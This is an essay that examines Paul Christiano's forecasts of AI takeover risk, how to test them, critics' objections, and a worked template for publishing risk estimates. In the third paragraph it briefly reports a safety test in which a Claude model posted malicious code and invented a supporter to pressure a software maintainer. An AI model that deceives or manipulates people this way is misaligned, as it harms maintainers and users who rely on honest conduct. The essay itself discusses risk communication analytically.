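Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto on 9 November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development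 continued as fast as possible.

A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows.

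These figures are consistent. A 50% chance over three years, spread evenly, would be about 21% a year, well above 10%. The two main forecasts cover clearly stated periods, and Christiano defines the event well enough that most people would recognise it.

Christiano also explained why he had become more worried. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) mentions hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano described a British safety test in which a Claude model posted malicious code and invented a supporter to pressure the software's maintainer. The mathematical results are evidence that powerful AI may arrive soon, and the safety test is evidence that such AI may behave badly. The figures of 10% and 50% are still Christiano's judgement, because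 neither piece of evidence leads directly to a number.

Christiano's forecasts can be tested as time passes. Suppose a reader thinks his view and a view with no risk are equally likely. Given his 10% forecast, a year without a takeover should lower the reader's confidence in his view only from 50% to 47%. Given his 50% forecast, three years in which AI developers race ahead without a takeover should lower it from 50% to 33%. His forecast of superintelligence can be tested earlier. If development doesn't slow and there is no superintelligence by November 2027, a reader who gave equal weight to his one-in-three forecast and to the view that superintelligence was impossible should lower their confidence in his forecast to 40%.

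If governments or companies slow AI development, the forecast of a roughly 50% chance will go untested, because it applies only if they don't. Three years without a catastrophe would then not be evidence that the warning was exaggerated.

Some headlines made stronger claims than Christiano did. The subtitle of Wells's article is that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said that many people would be reasonably likely to die in a takeover, and that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause of death need not be probable. Cancer is the leading cause in Canada but accounts for only about a quarter of deaths. Similarly, "about 10%" is more exact than what he told Patel, which was that the figure was closer to 10% than to 1%, as any figure above 5.5% would be.

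### Which misleads more, warning or silence?

Several critics think warnings like Christiano's do harm. Marcus (2026) wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* in response to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus accepts that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks, but thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. He still found Coxon's account useful as evidence of what people inside the companies believe. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, likewise distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

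Others suspect the motives behind the warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that this story distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

The commercial motive is a poor explanation of Christiano's statement. He told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which would do little to help OpenAI's business. A motive would be a reason to check a claim, but it wouldn't show whether the claim is true.

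Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract people from AI's immediate harms by showing headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, immediate harms concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't show how years of such headlines affect what journalists cover or what governments fund.

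The opposite complaint is that playing the risk down misleads people more. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Christiano seems to have felt a duty to speak. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he wrote, on joining the board, that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

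Someone who believes the risk is 10% and says nothing lets the public assume that insiders aren't worried. NASA's early restraint over 2024 YR4 had a mild version of this effect, although NASA had good reason to expect the risk to vanish. But an alarming phrase without a number can mislead just as badly, and adding the number is easy. Critics would still dispute Christiano's 10%, but they would at least be responding to a claim he had made.

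### A sample statement

A public estimate of AI risk could look like this. The organisation and all the figures are invented.

> As of 1 December 2026, we estimate a 4% chance that, by 31 December 2027, an AI system acting mostly without human direction will carry out a cyberattack that causes at least $10 billion of damage. We assume that AI developers keep their current safeguards. We based our estimate on tests of three models, two smaller attacks this year, and our own judgement of how well the tests predict attacks on real networks. We expect results from a harder test in March. There is a 75% chance that they will lower our estimate to about 2%, and a 25% chance that they will raise it to about 10%. The theft of a leading model would also raise it, and better defences at major companies would lower it. We will publish the new figure by 31 March, whether it rises or falls.

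The event has to be defined specifically enough that people who disagree about the risk would agree on whether it had happened. They would still argue about whether "serious harm from AI" had occurred, but if the definition includes a damage figure, they can use insurers' and governments' estimates to settle the question, at least roughly.

A published risk estimate should cover a period with a fixed end date. A warning that something may happen "within three years" can be repeated every year and never expire, unless each version is dated. With a fixed end date, the estimate should also fall as the date approaches. If half the period passes without a catastrophe and nothing else changes, a 4% estimate should drop to about 2%, and readers shouldn't mistake this drop for evidence that AI has become safer.

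The date of an estimate shows which data it includes. Old figures stay online for years, and the date lets someone who finds a 4% estimate in May know to look for the revision published in March. Stating the assumption about safeguards makes clear whether the estimate accounts for efforts to prevent the catastrophe, just as astronomers' convention of ignoring deflection does for an asteroid's impact probability.

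An organisation that reports the tests separately from its own judgement shows critics where to look for mistakes. It also helps readers see whether the estimate is low because good tests found little danger or because nobody has tested much.

Publishing a forecast of the next change prepares readers for either result. The estimate will probably fall to 2% in March, but the published 4% already takes this into account, because it is the average of the two possible estimates weighted by their probabilities (0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%). If the estimate rises to 10% instead, readers will know that the organisation had given this a one-in-four chance.

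The list of other things that would change the estimate should include some that would lower it. Writing the list in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result later, and the promised publication date stops the organisation from waiting for a better result.
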